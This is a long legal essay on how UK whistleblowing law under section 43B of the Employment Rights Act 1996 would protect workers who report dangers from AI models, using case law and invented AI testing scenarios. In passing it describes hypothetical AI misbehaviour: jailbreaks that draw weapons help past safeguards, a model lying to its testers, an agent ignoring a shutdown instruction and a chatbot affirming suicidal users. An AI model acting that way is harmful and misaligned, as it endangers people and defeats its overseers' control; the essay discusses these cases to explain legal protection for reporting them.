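The evaluator has the best evidence. If her 200 requests are a fair sample of their kind, the 95% confidence interval around her 6% failure rate runs from about 3.5% to 10%. She gave her manager the correct figures, so she avoided Dr William's mistake. She can reasonably believe that the safeguards fail on some dangerous requests. To believe that this tends to show a danger, she also needs grounds for thinking that the replies could help someone do harm. Her training and her company's risk reports would support that view.

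She is also the easiest of the three to cross-examine. If an automatic grader had marked the replies and nine of the 12 "failures" were refusals, the company would ask whether she had read the replies herself. It would also ask whether she had tested the model with all its safeguards switched on. An honest mistake about either would not necessarily defeat her claim, but a tribunal would be less forgiving if she knew of the problem and said nothing, or if she could have checked in ten minutes.

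The engineer has seen nothing himself, but a belief based on hearsay can still be reasonable. Dr Soh and Mr Babula both passed on what students had told them. "The woman who ran the tests told me that 12 of 200 failed" is a much better basis than a canteen rumour. If he builds payment systems and cannot open the safety team's files, a tribunal should not expect him to have studied them. If the test report was in a shared folder and he understood such reports, it might well ask why he didn't look. He would do best to say where his information came from, because under *Darnton* a worker who claims first-hand knowledge invites more scrutiny of the facts.

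Ten replies from a model can be enough to show that something happens, but not how often. If one of them explained how to make a poison, a contractor who read them could reasonably believe that the model sometimes does this. A claim that the model "usually" does it would have little support, because one failure in ten gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 40% for the failure rate. Ten harmless replies would be weak evidence that the model doesn't do this, since a model with a true failure rate of 6% would produce no failures in ten random replies about 54% of the time. Whether the contractor counts as a worker under the Act is a separate question.

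How the ten replies were chosen also matters. If the contractor knew that a colleague had picked them as the worst of thousands, he could still reasonably report what they contained, but could not reasonably treat them as typical. If he did not know, a tribunal should judge him on the facts as he understood them, and might find his belief reasonable even though the sample was badly misleading.

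## The public interest requirement

Since June 2013, a worker must also reasonably believe that her disclosure is in the public interest. The second and third of Judge Auerbach's questions cover this. Most people who warn that an AI model is dangerous should meet this requirement easily. It is harder to meet when the worker has a personal stake in the matter, such as her pay, her reputation or her team's budget.

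### Why Parliament added it

Parliament added the public interest requirement in response to *Parkins v Sodexho*, a 2001 Employment Appeal Tribunal decision. An employee lost his job after complaining that he had to operate a machine without supervision. He said this was a breach of his employment contract as well as a health and safety matter. The tribunal saw no reason why "legal obligation" in section 43B should exclude obligations under the worker's own contract. Almost any complaint about a worker's own terms could then qualify. The *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013 Explanatory Notes* (2013) say the decision led to claims that people would not otherwise have brought.

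Section 17 of the Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013 inserted the words "is made in the public interest and" into section 43B. The explanatory notes give the example of a worker who receives too little holiday pay, which is normally a personal matter.

Parliament could instead have excluded obligations that an employer owes only to the worker concerned. In a speech quoted in Employment Cases Update's *Chesterton Global Ltd & Anor v Nurmohamed & Anor* (2017), the minister, Norman Lamb, opposed an amendment that would have done this, arguing that a breach of one worker's contract can sometimes matter to the wider public. He also pointed out that the employee in *Parkins* could have presented the same complaint as a health and safety issue.

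Baroness Turner told a Lords committee that trade unions feared the new public interest wording would weaken protection for people who report dangers at work (Hansard, 2012). She recalled the fatal accident on the Piper Alpha oil platform, where workers on short-term contracts had been afraid to raise safety concerns in case their contracts were not renewed. Parallel Parliament's *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Bill Debate* (2013) records that she later tabled an amendment about the health, safety and general interests of the workforce, but did not press it. The government replied that her wording would have protected fewer disclosures than its own. As a result, the Act does not say whether a danger confined to a company's own staff is a matter of public interest.

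### Good faith

Before the 2013 changes, a worker also had to make her disclosure in good faith, unless she made it while getting legal advice. Under *Street v Derbyshire Unemployed Workers Centre* (2004), she failed this test if her main purpose was not to put right a matter on the statutory list. A worker with a grudge could lose her claim even if her information was accurate and important.

Section 18 of the 2013 Act removed good faith as a condition. If a tribunal finds that a worker acted in bad faith, it can now reduce her compensation by up to 25%, but she does not lose the claim. Viscount Younger, the minister in the Lords, explained the change. According to Parallel Parliament, he accepted that keeping good faith alongside the new public interest test might put people off speaking up, but he still wanted tribunals to be able to consider motive. The Court of Appeal later remarked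 in *Chesterton* that none of the material before it explained the change.

Brightmine's *Government amendment to whistleblowing legislation* quotes a critic of the compromise who expected a flood of self-interested claims, since bad faith would reduce a claimant's compensation by a quarter at most. Suppose a tester reports failed safeguards mainly because she wants her manager's job. Her report can still qualify if she also reasonably believes that it is in the public interest, but a tribunal that would otherwise have awarded her £40,000 could reduce the award to £30,000.

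### Chesterton v Nurmohamed

Mohamed Nurmohamed ran the Mayfair office of Chestertons, a London estate agency. At the start of 2013 the company began to base its sales staff's commission largely on profits instead of revenue. Nurmohamed expected to lose a lot of money, but agreed to a modified version of the scheme and monitored the internal accounts.

In August he told the director for the London area that the accounts understated his office's profits. One of his examples was a charge for a staff bonus that nobody had received. He said the accounts were being manipulated to benefit the shareholders. He repeated the allegation to the head of human resources in September and to the London director on 8 October. By then he alleged that the company had misstated £2 million to £3 million of costs and liabilities across its offices, affecting the earnings of more than 100 senior managers. Chestertons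 dismissed him nine days later.

The employment tribunal found that he was most concerned about himself but also had the other managers in mind, because he had suggested that the director look at other offices' accounts. It decided that 100 managers were a large enough section of the public, and he won. The company appealed to the Employment Appeal Tribunal and then to the Court of Appeal, and lost both times.

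In the Court of Appeal, the company argued that workers' shared interest in their own pay could never meet the public interest requirement, however many of them there were. It said the disclosure had to serve somebody outside the workforce. A report that hospital doctors were working excessive hours would qualify, for example, because tired doctors put patients at risk. The charity Public Concern at Work argued instead that a disclosure should qualify if it serves the interests of even one person besides the worker.

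Lord Justice Underhill rejected the charity's rule because a complaint about holiday pay might gain protection only when the employer recruited a second person with the same problem. In his view, the character of the interest matters more than the number of people who share it. He found the company's argument tempting but would not rule out that a very large number of workers could be enough. He told tribunals to be cautious about reaching that conclusion. Lord Justice Beatson agreed, and thought the company's rule might discourage people from reporting, say, that an employer was miscalculating holiday pay for thousands of staff.

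Underhill thought that four factors suggested by Nurmohamed's barrister "may be a useful tool":

- **Numbers:** how many people's interests the disclosure served.
- **Interests:** what those interests were and how far the wrongdoing affected them. A direct effect on something very important counts for more than a trivial or indirect one.
- **Wrongdoing:** what kind it was. Deliberate wrongdoing counts for more than a mistake.
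- **Wrongdoer:** who was responsible. A large or prominent organisation makes public interest more likely, although the barrister himself warned against taking this too far.

Nurmohamed could rely on more than the interests of the 100 managers. He had alleged that a prominent company was deliberately misstating its accounts by millions of pounds. These accounts were internal, but Underhill noted that internal accounts feed into the ones a company must produce by law.

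Tribunals have to look at all the circumstances. In *Dobbie v Felton (t/a Feltons Solicitors)* (2021), a lawyer had told his firm that it was overcharging an important client. The employment tribunal decided, mainly from the wording of his email, that he saw this as a private matter. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the employment tribunal's reasons did not show that it had applied the right test or considered every relevant factor.

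### What she must believe, and when

When a worker makes a disclosure, she must believe that it is in the public interest. Underhill said in *Chesterton* that she does not lose protection by relying at the hearing on reasons that were not in her head at the time. A tribunal may also find her belief reasonable on grounds that had never occurred to her. Nurmohamed, for instance, had not been thinking of potential buyers of Chestertons, who might have relied on the false accounts, but his barrister observed that he could still have used them to show that his belief was reasonable. If a worker can give no credible reason for her belief, though, a tribunal may doubt that she held it.

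The public interest does not have to be a worker's main motive either. Underhill was "inclined to think" that it need not be part of her motive at all, and the Employment Appeal Tribunal adopted this view in *Bibescu*, the accountant's case from February 2026. The employment tribunal had found that the accountant raised the subcontractor's status to damage him. Lord Fairley held that, even if this was her only motive, the tribunal still had to decide whether she believed her disclosure was in the public interest. Lewis Silkin says that a worker acting purely in self-interest will not be protected, which is too simple if "acting" refers to motive.

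Samir Ibrahim, an interpreter for international patients at a private hospital, litigated the distinction between motive and belief for more than seven years. In March 2016 he asked managers to investigate rumours that he had leaked patients' confidential information, because he needed to clear his name. An employment tribunal ruled that he had spoken up for that purpose and not in the public interest. In *Ibrahim v HCA International Ltd* (2019), he persuaded the Court of Appeal that this did not settle whether he believed the disclosure was in the public interest. Lord Justice Bean explained that a predominant motive is not the same as a belief. Ibrahim had not mentioned the public interest at the time, which counted against him but was not conclusive, and the court sent the case back to the tribunal.

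Ibrahim lost again in November 2024. The Employment Tribunals' decision in *Mr S Ibrahim v HCA International Limited* shows how hard it is to prove what someone believed years earlier. In his third witness statement, written more than eight years after the events, Ibrahim said that patients and the hospital also needed an investigation. But under cross-examination he said that he had not had the public interest in mind, and twice said that he did not know whether his disclosure was in the public interest. Judge Ayre found these answers significant because they matched his emails from 2016. She had no doubt that a report of real breaches of patient confidentiality would be in the public interest, but Ibrahim had complained about false rumours about himself.

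A worker can therefore rely on reasons she thinks of later, but she must have believed that the disclosure was in the public interest when she made it. A tester can protect herself by saying in her first message who might get hurt, even if she is also angry about how her manager has treated her.

The evaluator did not mention the public when she told her manager about the 12 failures. But since her job is to find out whether models are dangerous, a tribunal would probably accept that she had other people in mind. If she also hoped the report would help her career, that would not disqualify it.

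### Four AI disclosures

The four factors are most useful when a worker has a personal interest in what she discloses. The table applies them to four invented disclosures. The company is well known in every case, so the fourth factor always favours the worker. Whether each disclosure also falls within one of the Act's categories is a separate question.

| Disclosure | Numbers | Interests | Wrongdoing | Likely result |
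|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards fail on a widely used model | Potentially millions of users, and anyone they might harm | Life and health | Deliberate if managers know and carry on, otherwise perhaps a mistake | Easy pass |
| The company withholds computing power it promised to a safety team | A small team, or everyone its work was meant to protect | The team's working conditions, or public safety | Probably deliberate | Mixed |
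| A researcher's name is missing from a paper | One person | Reputation and career | Possibly deliberate | Fail |
| Work harms the company's data labellers | Dozens to thousands | Mental health | Deliberate if managers ignore complaints | Mixed, but a probable pass if the harm is serious |

The safeguards case easily meets the public interest requirement, even if nobody has broken the law. Underhill used "wrongdoing" as shorthand for the matters on the statutory list, and acknowledged that some of them might arise without anyone being at fault. Before the release, the evaluator's company may have done nothing deliberate, so the third factor supports her less. The number of people at risk and the seriousness of the danger more than make up for that.

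Whether a complaint about computing power meets the requirement depends largely on what the worker believed about the consequences of the shortage. "We were promised 1,000 chips and got 200, so I can't finish my project" sounds like an argument about resources. "We got 200, so nobody will test the model for help with weapons before release" is closer to the example of the overworked doctors. The same person could honestly send either message. If she sent only the first, she would need other evidence that she was thinking about safety at the time.

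The quarrel over credit fails the public interest requirement because the interest is personal, even if the employer is famous. The researcher's case would not be much stronger if three others had also been left off the paper. If her complaint is that her co-authors removed her name after she objected to fabricated safety results, she should report the fabricated results. A tribunal could treat that as a matter of public interest even if she mainly wanted her name back.

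Data labellers read and tag material used to train a company's models, and some of it is horrific. An engineer who reports that the work is making hundreds of them ill has no personal interest in the complaint and should easily meet the requirement. A labeller who reports the same thing has a personal interest, but she also serves her colleagues' interest in their health, which matters more than commission. Her case would be weaker if she complained only about her own uncomfortable chair. Underhill recognised that a minor breach of health and safety law could be a private matter, so the unions' fear had some basis. Tribunals should still be slow to reject such a complaint without a full hearing. Personnel Today reports that in *Morgan v Royal Mencap Society* the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that a tribunal had been wrong to strike out a claim on the public interest test.

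### When disclosure could itself do harm

An AI company might argue that revealing a weakness in its safeguards is against the public interest because criminals could use it. It might say the same about revealing trade secrets that a foreign rival with lower safety standards could copy.

This argument has some support in section 43B, which requires the worker to believe that the *disclosure* is in the public interest, not just that its subject is important. But the argument fails against a worker who tells her own manager, since she has published nothing. It is also weak against a report to a suitable regulator, which needs to know about the weakness and has no reason to publish the details.

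The argument is strongest when the worker goes to the press, but in that case the company would do better to rely on section 43G of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*. The public interest test requires only that the worker reasonably believes the disclosure is in the public interest, whereas under section 43G the tribunal decides for itself whether going to the press was reasonable, and it must consider who received the disclosure.

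Section 43G also requires the tribunal to consider whether the disclosure breached a duty of confidentiality that the employer owed to someone else, such as a duty to protect a customer's data or a partner's unreleased model. The section's list of factors does not include the employer's own trade secrets, but a tribunal could consider them as part of all the circumstances.

A tester who goes to a newspaper can weaken the company's argument by leaving out whatever a criminal could use. She could report the failure rate and the kind of harm without revealing the requests that got past the safeguards.

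## Danger to health or safety without a breach of law

A disclosure in the public interest qualifies only if it also tends to show something on the statutory list. A worker who thinks an AI practice is dangerous, but cannot name a law against it, will usually have to rely on paragraph (d) of section 43B of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*. Under that paragraph, her information must tend to show that "the health or safety of any individual has been ...".

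According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's guide *AI regulation in the UK*, the UK, unlike the EU in its AI Act, has not banned any specific application of AI, though general laws such as those on data protection and discrimination still apply.

### The argument from the wording

The argument that paragraph (d) covers lawful but dangerous AI development has four premises:

1. The paragraph does not require anyone to have broken the law.
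2. "Any individual" includes members of the public, in Britain or abroad.
3. To endanger people is to expose them to a risk of harm, whether or not harm follows.
4. Information about an AI system can tend to show that it exposes somebody to such a risk.

If all four are true, a worker who reports such a practice can make a qualifying disclosure, as long as she also meets the tests of reasonable belief and public interest.

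The other paragraphs in the list support the view that a danger to health or safety need not be unlawful to fall under paragraph (d). Paragraph (a) already covers crimes, and paragraph (b) covers breaches of any legal obligation, so paragraph (d) would add almost nothing if it covered only unlawful dangers.

The Act also covers danger to "any individual", not just to workers. *Whistleblowing and whistleblowers*, guidance for staff of the workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), lists customers, patients, consumers and members of the public among the people whose safety counts. Under section 43B(2), the danger can arise in the United Kingdom or elsewhere. The worker must ordinarily work in Great Britain, but HSE accepts that she can report malpractice at her company's offices abroad. A tester in London could therefore base a qualifying disclosure on a danger to users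 in Brazil.

Paragraph (d) requires only that health or safety be endangered, whereas paragraph (e), on the environment, requires actual or likely damage, so a worker can report a near miss under paragraph (d). For example, a medical chatbot endangers a patient if it tells him to take ten times the right dose, even if a nurse notices in time to prevent harm.

Whether information about an AI system tends to show a danger depends on the facts. If an engineer reported that a self-driving car fails to stop at red lights, few people would doubt that the information tends to show one. A company could more easily dispute the danger if its system only produced text, or had only ever run on the company's own computers.

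### Driving in the snow

The best authority on dangers that involve no breach of law is *Norbrook Laboratories v Shaw*. Mr Shaw joined Norbrook in October 2010 and managed a sales team who drove to customers all over the country. Heavy snow soon covered the roads and closed main motorways. On 30 November he asked the health and safety manager whether the company had a policy on driving in snow and whether anyone had assessed the risk. The manager answered no to both questions but made some suggestions. Shaw replied that his team were under a lot of pressure to stay on the roads "and it is dangerous". On 6 December he told human resources that he knew how dangerous it could be because he had spent most of two days driving through snow himself.

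After Norbrook dismissed him, Shaw claimed that these emails were protected disclosures. Norbrook's barrister argued that a disclosure must be about an underlying wrongdoing or failure, and that Shaw had identified none. Mrs Justice Slade of the Employment Appeal Tribunal disagreed. She said that endangering somebody may involve a breach of a legal obligation, but that Parliament had put danger in a separate paragraph, which "shows that it is not restricted to breaches of a legal obligation".

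Employment tribunals should follow Slade's reasoning, because it did not depend on any breach of law and it answered an argument that the company in that case had put to her. An AI company could still try to play the ruling down. Slade was deciding a preliminary point, whether the emails were capable of qualifying, and her decision only allowed the claim to go to a full hearing. Shaw, who represented himself, had also alleged several breaches of health and safety law, including a failure to assess the risk, so the danger in his case may have been unlawful.

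The case also helps workers who cannot say exactly who is in danger. Human resources had asked Shaw which members of his team the weather affected, and he answered that it would vary with the day, time and place. The company complained that this was too vague, since it had 16 sales territories, but Slade found it unsurprising that Shaw had not been more specific, given that conditions would change. A tester cannot name the future user who will get dangerous instructions from a model, or that user's victim, and under *Norbrook* she should not have to. Her task is still harder than Shaw's, because the danger of driving in snow is obvious, while she may have to explain how a model's answer could hurt anybody.

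No reported UK decision appears to have applied paragraph (d) to the development of an AI system. The argument that it applies rests on the wording of the Act and on cases about other dangers, and a company could raise several objections to it.

### "Failure" and "wrongdoing"

A danger to somebody's health is a "relevant failure" under the Act even if everybody involved has done their job properly. The word "failure" suggests that somebody must have failed to do something they should have done, but section 43B(5) defines "the relevant failure" as the matter falling within the listed paragraphs.

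The handbook of the FCA, the financial services regulator, seems to strengthen the objection. Its summary of section 43B calls every item on the list a "failure" that somebody has committed, is committing or is likely to commit. It describes paragraph (d) as "the putting of the health and safety of an individual in danger", which implies that a person must do the endangering. A regulator's summary cannot change what Parliament enacted, and even on the FCA's wording the person's act need not be unlawful, so releasing a dangerous model could count.

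The government's *Whistleblowing guidance for employers* uses the word "wrongdoing" throughout, but it lists danger to health and safety separately from breach of a legal obligation. Its example of a danger is that customers have eaten contaminated food. Serving such food would probably break food safety law too, so the example does not settle whether a danger that breaks no law counts. *Chesterton* is more helpful, since Lord Justice Underhill used "wrongdoing" even for matters that may be nobody's fault.

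Whistleblowing International Network's *A Tech Workers Guide to Whistleblowing*, produced with the British charity Protect and The Signals Network, says that "wrongdoing does not necessarily mean illegality". It also warns that unethical behaviour or poor practice may not be enough on its own, and advises workers to identify a category and explain how their concern fits it. This advice is sound, because a tester who writes that releasing a model would be "irresponsible" has made an ethical criticism, which is not one of the categories. She should also say whom the model could hurt and how.

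Parallel Parliament's *Disclosure of Information* (2026) records a written question about whether the government would amend the 1998 Act to protect people who blow the whistle on illegal and on unethical practices at work. Kate Dearden, a minister in what was then the Department for Business and Trade, replied on 10 February 2026 that the law protects workers who blow the whistle on "wrongdoing" and meet certain conditions. She did not address unethical practices separately. She accepted that the framework may not be working as well as it should, and said that the government had committed to exploring reform.

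A company might cite her answer to argue that lawful conduct falls outside the Act. But she did not say that, and a minister's statement in 2026 is poor evidence of what Parliament meant in 1998. Her answer does show that workers cannot count on the government to tell them whether the Act covers a dangerous but lawful practice.

### A law made for workplaces

Paragraph (d) of section 43B is not limited to dangers connected with the employee's work. A company could also argue that Parliament was thinking of unguarded machines and unsafe oil platforms, not software that strangers use at home, and that may well be true, but the words Parliament chose are wider. By comparison, section 44 of the same Act, which separately protects employees who raise certain health and safety concerns, has a paragraph that applies only to harmful circumstances connected with the employee's work.

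The danger does not have to be physical either. In *Fincham v HM Prison Service* (2002), a woman told the Prison Service that she was under pressure and stress. The Employment Appeal Tribunal said this could only be a statement that her health was in danger or likely to be. She would now also have to meet the public interest requirement, and a complaint about one person's stress might not meet it. The decision is still useful to somebody who reports that a chatbot is making its users ill. The government's factsheet on the *Employment Rights Act 2025* similarly suggests that reports of sexual harassment could already come under this category.

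The Act can cover harm from large language models even though they did not exist when Parliament passed it in 1998. British courts generally treat a statute as "always speaking", meaning that its words can apply to things invented later. A judge who accepted that a chatbot had put a patient's life at risk would need a good reason to find that the health of an "individual" had not been "endangered".

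### Harm that depends on a user

Many AI dangers depend on what a user later decides to do. If a model explains how to make a poison, for example, a person must still give it to someone. A company might say that any danger comes from that person, for whom it is not responsible.

The Employment Appeal Tribunal rejected a related argument in 2008. Thompsons Solicitors' *Hibbins v Hesters Way Neighbourhood Project* describes the case. Ms Hibbins taught languages for a network of community projects in Gloucestershire, including Hesters Way. In December 2006 she read that the police wanted information about a named suspect in a rape case. She had interviewed him as a possible student, so she gave the police his contact details. A manager was supportive when she told him, but she said he became very angry in a later conversation. She resigned and brought a whistleblowing claim.

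Her employer argued that the legislation covers only wrongdoing by an employer, and the employment tribunal agreed. The appeal tribunal disagreed, holding that "there is no limitation whatsoever on the people or the entities" whose wrongdoing a worker can report. The rule that lets a worker report somebody else's conduct directly to that person would be pointless if only the employer's conduct counted. The appeal tribunal was also concerned that the employer's reading would leave people unprotected if they discovered fraud at a business where they worked but which did not employ them.

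According to Thompsons Solicitors, the reasoning was based partly on the words "a person" in paragraph (b), which covers legal obligations. Paragraph (d) does not mention a person, so there is even less reason to limit it to dangers that the employer creates. The danger in Norbrook, for example, came from snow, which the employer did not create.

The user's role can still weaken a worker's evidence. If anyone could find the same instructions in a library book, a model that repeats them may not increase the danger. The disclosure will be stronger if the worker explains what the model adds, such as corrections to a novice's mistakes or a substitute for an ingredient he cannot buy.

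### Training and release

The most difficult objection is that the danger is remote. Training a model does not itself injure anyone. For harm to follow, the company may have to release the model, and a malicious user has to get past its safeguards, obtain useful help from it, and act on that help successfully.

Paragraph (d) does not limit the number of steps between a practice and an injury. Part of section 44, which covers employees who leave or refuse to return to a dangerous workplace, requires them to believe that the danger is "serious and imminent". Paragraph (d) contains neither word, but it does require that the danger has already arisen or is likely to arise.

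Tribunals have accepted indirect dangers before. One example is a 2019 appeal involving Newcastle upon Tyne Hospitals NHS Trust, available on BAILII. The employment tribunal had found that a worker made protected disclosures about a new rota system, which he reasonably believed was dangerous for patients. A rota might harm patients indirectly, for instance by leaving a ward so short of doctors that nobody notices in time that a patient is getting worse. Decisions about how to train and test an AI model can create similarly indirect dangers.

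Limiting paragraph (d) to injuries that are about to happen would also deny workers protection when a warning could do the most good. Coventry University's *AI whistleblowers* points out that people inside an AI company can detect harms during development or testing, before the public has access to the product.

Some claims will still fail because the danger is too remote. Suppose a researcher objects to a plan to train a model with ten times as much computing power as the last one. If he knows only that bigger models tend to be more capable, his information shows that the company will have a more capable model, but it does not tend to show that anybody is in danger. Like Mrs Capeling, who said that missing contracts put patients at risk but did not explain how, he has not connected the plan to any danger.

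His case would be stronger if he also reported that the previous model had nearly managed to guide a novice through making a nerve agent, and that the company had no plans to test the new one for this before releasing it. A colleague who tested the finished model and found that it could do this would have a much stronger case still because, although she too is several steps away from any injury, she can explain each of them.

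### Which AI harms fit

Medical and vehicle systems fit paragraph (d) best. A driving system that fails to detect cyclists at dusk endangers people much as faulty brakes do. So does a program that misses one tumour in five when doctors rely on it to read scans. The law already regulates many such products, so a worker who reports the danger may also be able to rely on a breach of a legal obligation.

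Chatbot conversations linked to self-harm also fit this category well. Suppose a tester finds that, after several hours of conversation, a companion chatbot stops directing suicidal users to a helpline and starts agreeing with them that life is not worth living. The chatbot endangers these users even if, as the company may reply, they were already at risk. A hospital that leaves a medicine cabinet unlocked likewise endangers a suicidal patient, even though it did not make him suicidal. A worker who has read what the chatbot told a user who later died has much stronger information than one who knows only that he used it a week before his death.

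For people who test frontier models, this category is probably most important for reporting that a model can help with weapons. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by the research institute LawAI, describes a hypothetical company whose tests show that, with a little jailbreaking (wording requests to get round the safeguards), a model can give extremely effective help to someone making biological weapons. The company releases the model anyway. LawAI wrote the example to show a gap in Californian law, which protected only reports of illegality. In Britain, an employee who reported those test results could rely on paragraph (d), because a biological weapon endangers anyone near it.

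Only some cyberattacks endanger health or safety. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a model that can plan and carry out attacks causing tens of millions of dollars of damage and crippling critical infrastructure. Financial loss alone is not a danger to health or safety, however large the sum, but cutting off the power to a hospital is. A tester who finds that a model can break into computer networks should therefore say what those networks control.

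Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. Some researchers fear that this could eventually kill very large numbers of people, which would come within paragraph (d). A worker may find it difficult to link that fear to what she has seen. If an AI agent that runs equipment in a chemical plant ignores an instruction to shut down, the danger to the staff is easy to explain. But if a model lies to its testers in an artificial exercise, the result might be an early sign of loss of control or a quirk of the exercise. The worker would need to explain why she expects the same behaviour outside the test, and how it could harm people.

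Other harms, however serious, do not endanger health or safety. A recruitment tool that rejects women because of their sex may break equality law, and a worker could report it as a breach of a legal obligation, but it does not endanger the applicants. Discrimination falls under paragraph (d) only when it endangers someone's health or safety, as it would if a hospital's software gave black patients a lower priority than white patients with the same symptoms.

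Job losses are harder still for a worker to bring within the Act. A company can often lawfully sell a product that puts thousands of people out of work, and unemployment is not on the list. A worker might rely on *Fincham* to argue that losing a job can make people ill. That argument would make almost any business decision a danger to health, and a tribunal would probably want much more specific information before accepting it.

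### The American wording

American laws that protect reports of lawful dangers often use a narrower phrase than paragraph (d). Illinois protects an employee who believes in good faith that her employer's activity poses "a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety", and LawAI notes that the law for federal employees uses a similar expression. Senator Grassley's AI bill does too, and Bullock and Arnold think its wording will probably exclude fears of highly speculative future harms. Paragraph (d) contains neither "substantial" nor "specific", and a danger to one person is enough. The difference may matter less in practice, since a British worker with a highly speculative fear would struggle to show that her belief was reasonable.

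The American bill is wider in one respect, because it would also protect reports of security weaknesses that could let a foreign country steal a model's weights. A British tester who relied on paragraph (d) would have to explain whose health or safety the theft would endanger.

California has gone further than most states. Its frontier AI Act, which took effect at the start of 2026, expressly protects certain AI whistleblowers, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. LawAI criticised an early version of the bill for covering only very large risks, such as killing or seriously injuring more than 100 people, and only if they arose in one of four ways. A worker who reported that a model gave terrorists excellent advice on conventional explosives would probably have had no protection under that version, whereas paragraph (d) would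 easily cover her report in Britain.

### The evaluator's 12 failures

The evaluator can therefore rely on paragraph (d) even though no law forbids the release. She does not have to name a victim, and the paragraph applies even though a user would have to misuse the model before anyone got hurt. The model was still inside the company when she spoke to her manager, but the paragraph also covers people who are likely to be in danger, and the release was only a week away.

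The content of the 200 requests is crucial. Her results concern health and safety if the 12 that got through asked for help with poisons or bombs, but the same failure rate would be no use to her under this paragraph if they asked for pirated films or insulting poems about politicians. Her company called the requests "dangerous", which helps, but companies sometimes use that word for anything their models are supposed to refuse. She should be ready to show the tribunal what the model wrote in reply and how somebody could use it to hurt people.

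## How likely the danger must be

Most warnings about AI concern harm that has not happened and may never happen. Under paragraph (d) of *Employment Rights Act 1996, Section 43B*, a worker's information must tend to show that somebody's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". "Likely" applies only to future danger. A worker who warns about a model that her company has not yet released therefore has to know how probable a danger must be to count as "likely".

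### Kraus and the 50% line

The main authority is *Kraus v Penna Plc and Another*, which the Employment Appeal Tribunal decided in 2003. Penna had engaged Paul Kraus, a human resources consultant, to help its client Syltone with a reorganisation and redundancies. According to the Law Gazette's *Public interest disclosures*, he said he had told a Syltone director that the proposed redundancies could breach employment legislation and expose the company to claims. Personnel Today's *Tribunal ruling clarifies whistleblowing regulations* (2003) reports that his contract ended after two days. Syltone blamed his appearance, demeanour and lack of enthusiasm.

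The appeal tribunal held that Kraus had not made a qualifying disclosure. He needed to believe that his information tended to show a likely breach, and "likely" meant probable, or more probable than not. Because the reorganisation was at an early stage, he could have believed at most in "the possibility or the risk" of a breach, depending on what Syltone went on to do. The tribunal also refused to read "likely" as "may", noting that the subsection uses "likely" throughout. The threshold is therefore a probability above 50% in every category, including danger to health or safety.

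*Babula* overturned a different part of *Kraus*, the rule that a worker has no protection if the legal obligation she relies on does not exist. But the Court of Appeal said the result in *Kraus* was correct on its facts. The obvious explanation is that Kraus thought a breach was only possible, so the ruling on "likely" appears to have survived, and employment tribunals should still follow it.

The worker must reasonably believe her information tends to show that the danger is more likely than not. She does not have to prove that it was, and in *Bibescu* the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that it was wrong to demand such proof.

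People can reasonably disagree about a probability. In *Twist DX Ltd and Others v Dr Niall Armes* (2020), Mr Justice Linden said in the Employment Appeal Tribunal that a worker's view of what her information tends to show can be reasonable even if the tribunal disagrees with it. If one competent tester puts the chance of harm at 60% and another at 40%, a tribunal should not reject the first tester's claim merely because it prefers the lower figure.

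A worker also does not have to allow for every fact that might reduce the probability. In *Babula*, the Court of Appeal quoted a passage from the earlier appeal in *Bolton School v Evans*, which explains that information can tend to show a likely breach even if other factors would ultimately show that no breach is likely. By the same reasoning, a tester who had no reason to know about a second safety filter should not lose her claim because the filter made harm improbable.

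### "Could well happen"

Six years after *Kraus*, the House of Lords set a lower threshold for "likely" in disability law. The claimant in *SCA Packaging Ltd v Boyle (Northern Ireland)* had a condition that would produce nodules on her vocal cords unless she followed a regime that included not raising her voice. Her employer argued that she had no continuing disability, only a tendency to develop one. The Lords had to decide whether the condition was likely to come back if she stopped the regime. UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2009) reports that they interpreted "likely" as "could well happen" rather than "more probable than not".

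They had taken a similar approach in an earlier case about taking children into care. According to the case summary *Evidence allowed*, "likely" harm to a child meant a real possibility that nobody could sensibly ignore, given the nature and gravity of the feared harm. The worse the harm would be, the lower the probability needed. But the facts behind the fear still had to be proved, however strong the suspicion.

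"Likely" has a more demanding meaning elsewhere in the Employment Rights Act 1996 than it does in *Kraus*. Under section 129, a tribunal can grant interim relief only if the worker is "likely" to win at the full hearing, which requires considerably more than a 50% chance. The judge in the Employment Tribunal case *Mrs G Wilson v Diageo Scotland Limited* called the word a "(possibly unhelpful) term of art".

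No leading whistleblowing case has adopted the meaning from *Boyle*, although one of the many employment tribunal judgments may have. A worker could argue that *Kraus* itself borrowed from other areas of law. Casemine's *Kraus v. Penna Plc & Anor* lists the older cases behind its definition, one of which, *Taplin v Shippam* (1978), was about interim relief. The worker could also argue that whistleblowers usually have to speak before anyone knows how things will turn out.

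Her employer would reply that *Boyle* interpreted a different Act for a different purpose, whereas *Kraus* interpreted section 43B. An employment tribunal would probably agree. The Court of Appeal could decide the question afresh, but until it does, a worker should assume that "likely" means more than 50%.

### What has to be likely

*Kraus* does not settle what has to be more than 50% likely when the subject is danger. There are two ways to read paragraph (d):

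- **The injury reading:** it must be probable that somebody will suffer harm.
- **The exposure reading:** it must be probable that somebody will face a real risk of harm, even if the harm itself is improbable.

The wording favours the exposure reading, because endangering people means putting them at risk. A coach driver who takes 40 passengers home while drunk has endangered them, even if they all arrive safely. On the injury reading, a colleague who reported him afterwards would have to believe that a crash had been more likely than not, which is rarely the case even when the driver is drunk.

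The contrast with paragraph (e), which requires damage, also supports this reading. The Employment Appeal Tribunal's judgment in *Norbrook* mistakenly quotes paragraph (d) as also ending in "damaged", but it does not rule on what the paragraph means. Mr Shaw's emails in that case could qualify even though he described driving in snow as dangerous and did not say that a crash was probable.

The purpose of the legislation supports the same conclusion. *Whistling to no avail* quotes Richard Shepherd, the MP who introduced the bill, as wanting employees to be able to sound the alarm about malpractice that "threatens the safety of the public". *Twist DX* quotes a 2002 case in which Lord Justice Mummery included the detection of "potential dangers" among the Act's aims.

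A company's best reply is that the exposure reading makes the word "likely" redundant, because a chance of a risk is itself a risk. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company will release a model, and a 10% chance that the model would kill someone if released. People arguably face a 2% risk already, so a worker could say that people "are being" endangered today. Parliament must have meant "likely" to exclude something, and *Kraus* held that a mere risk was not enough.

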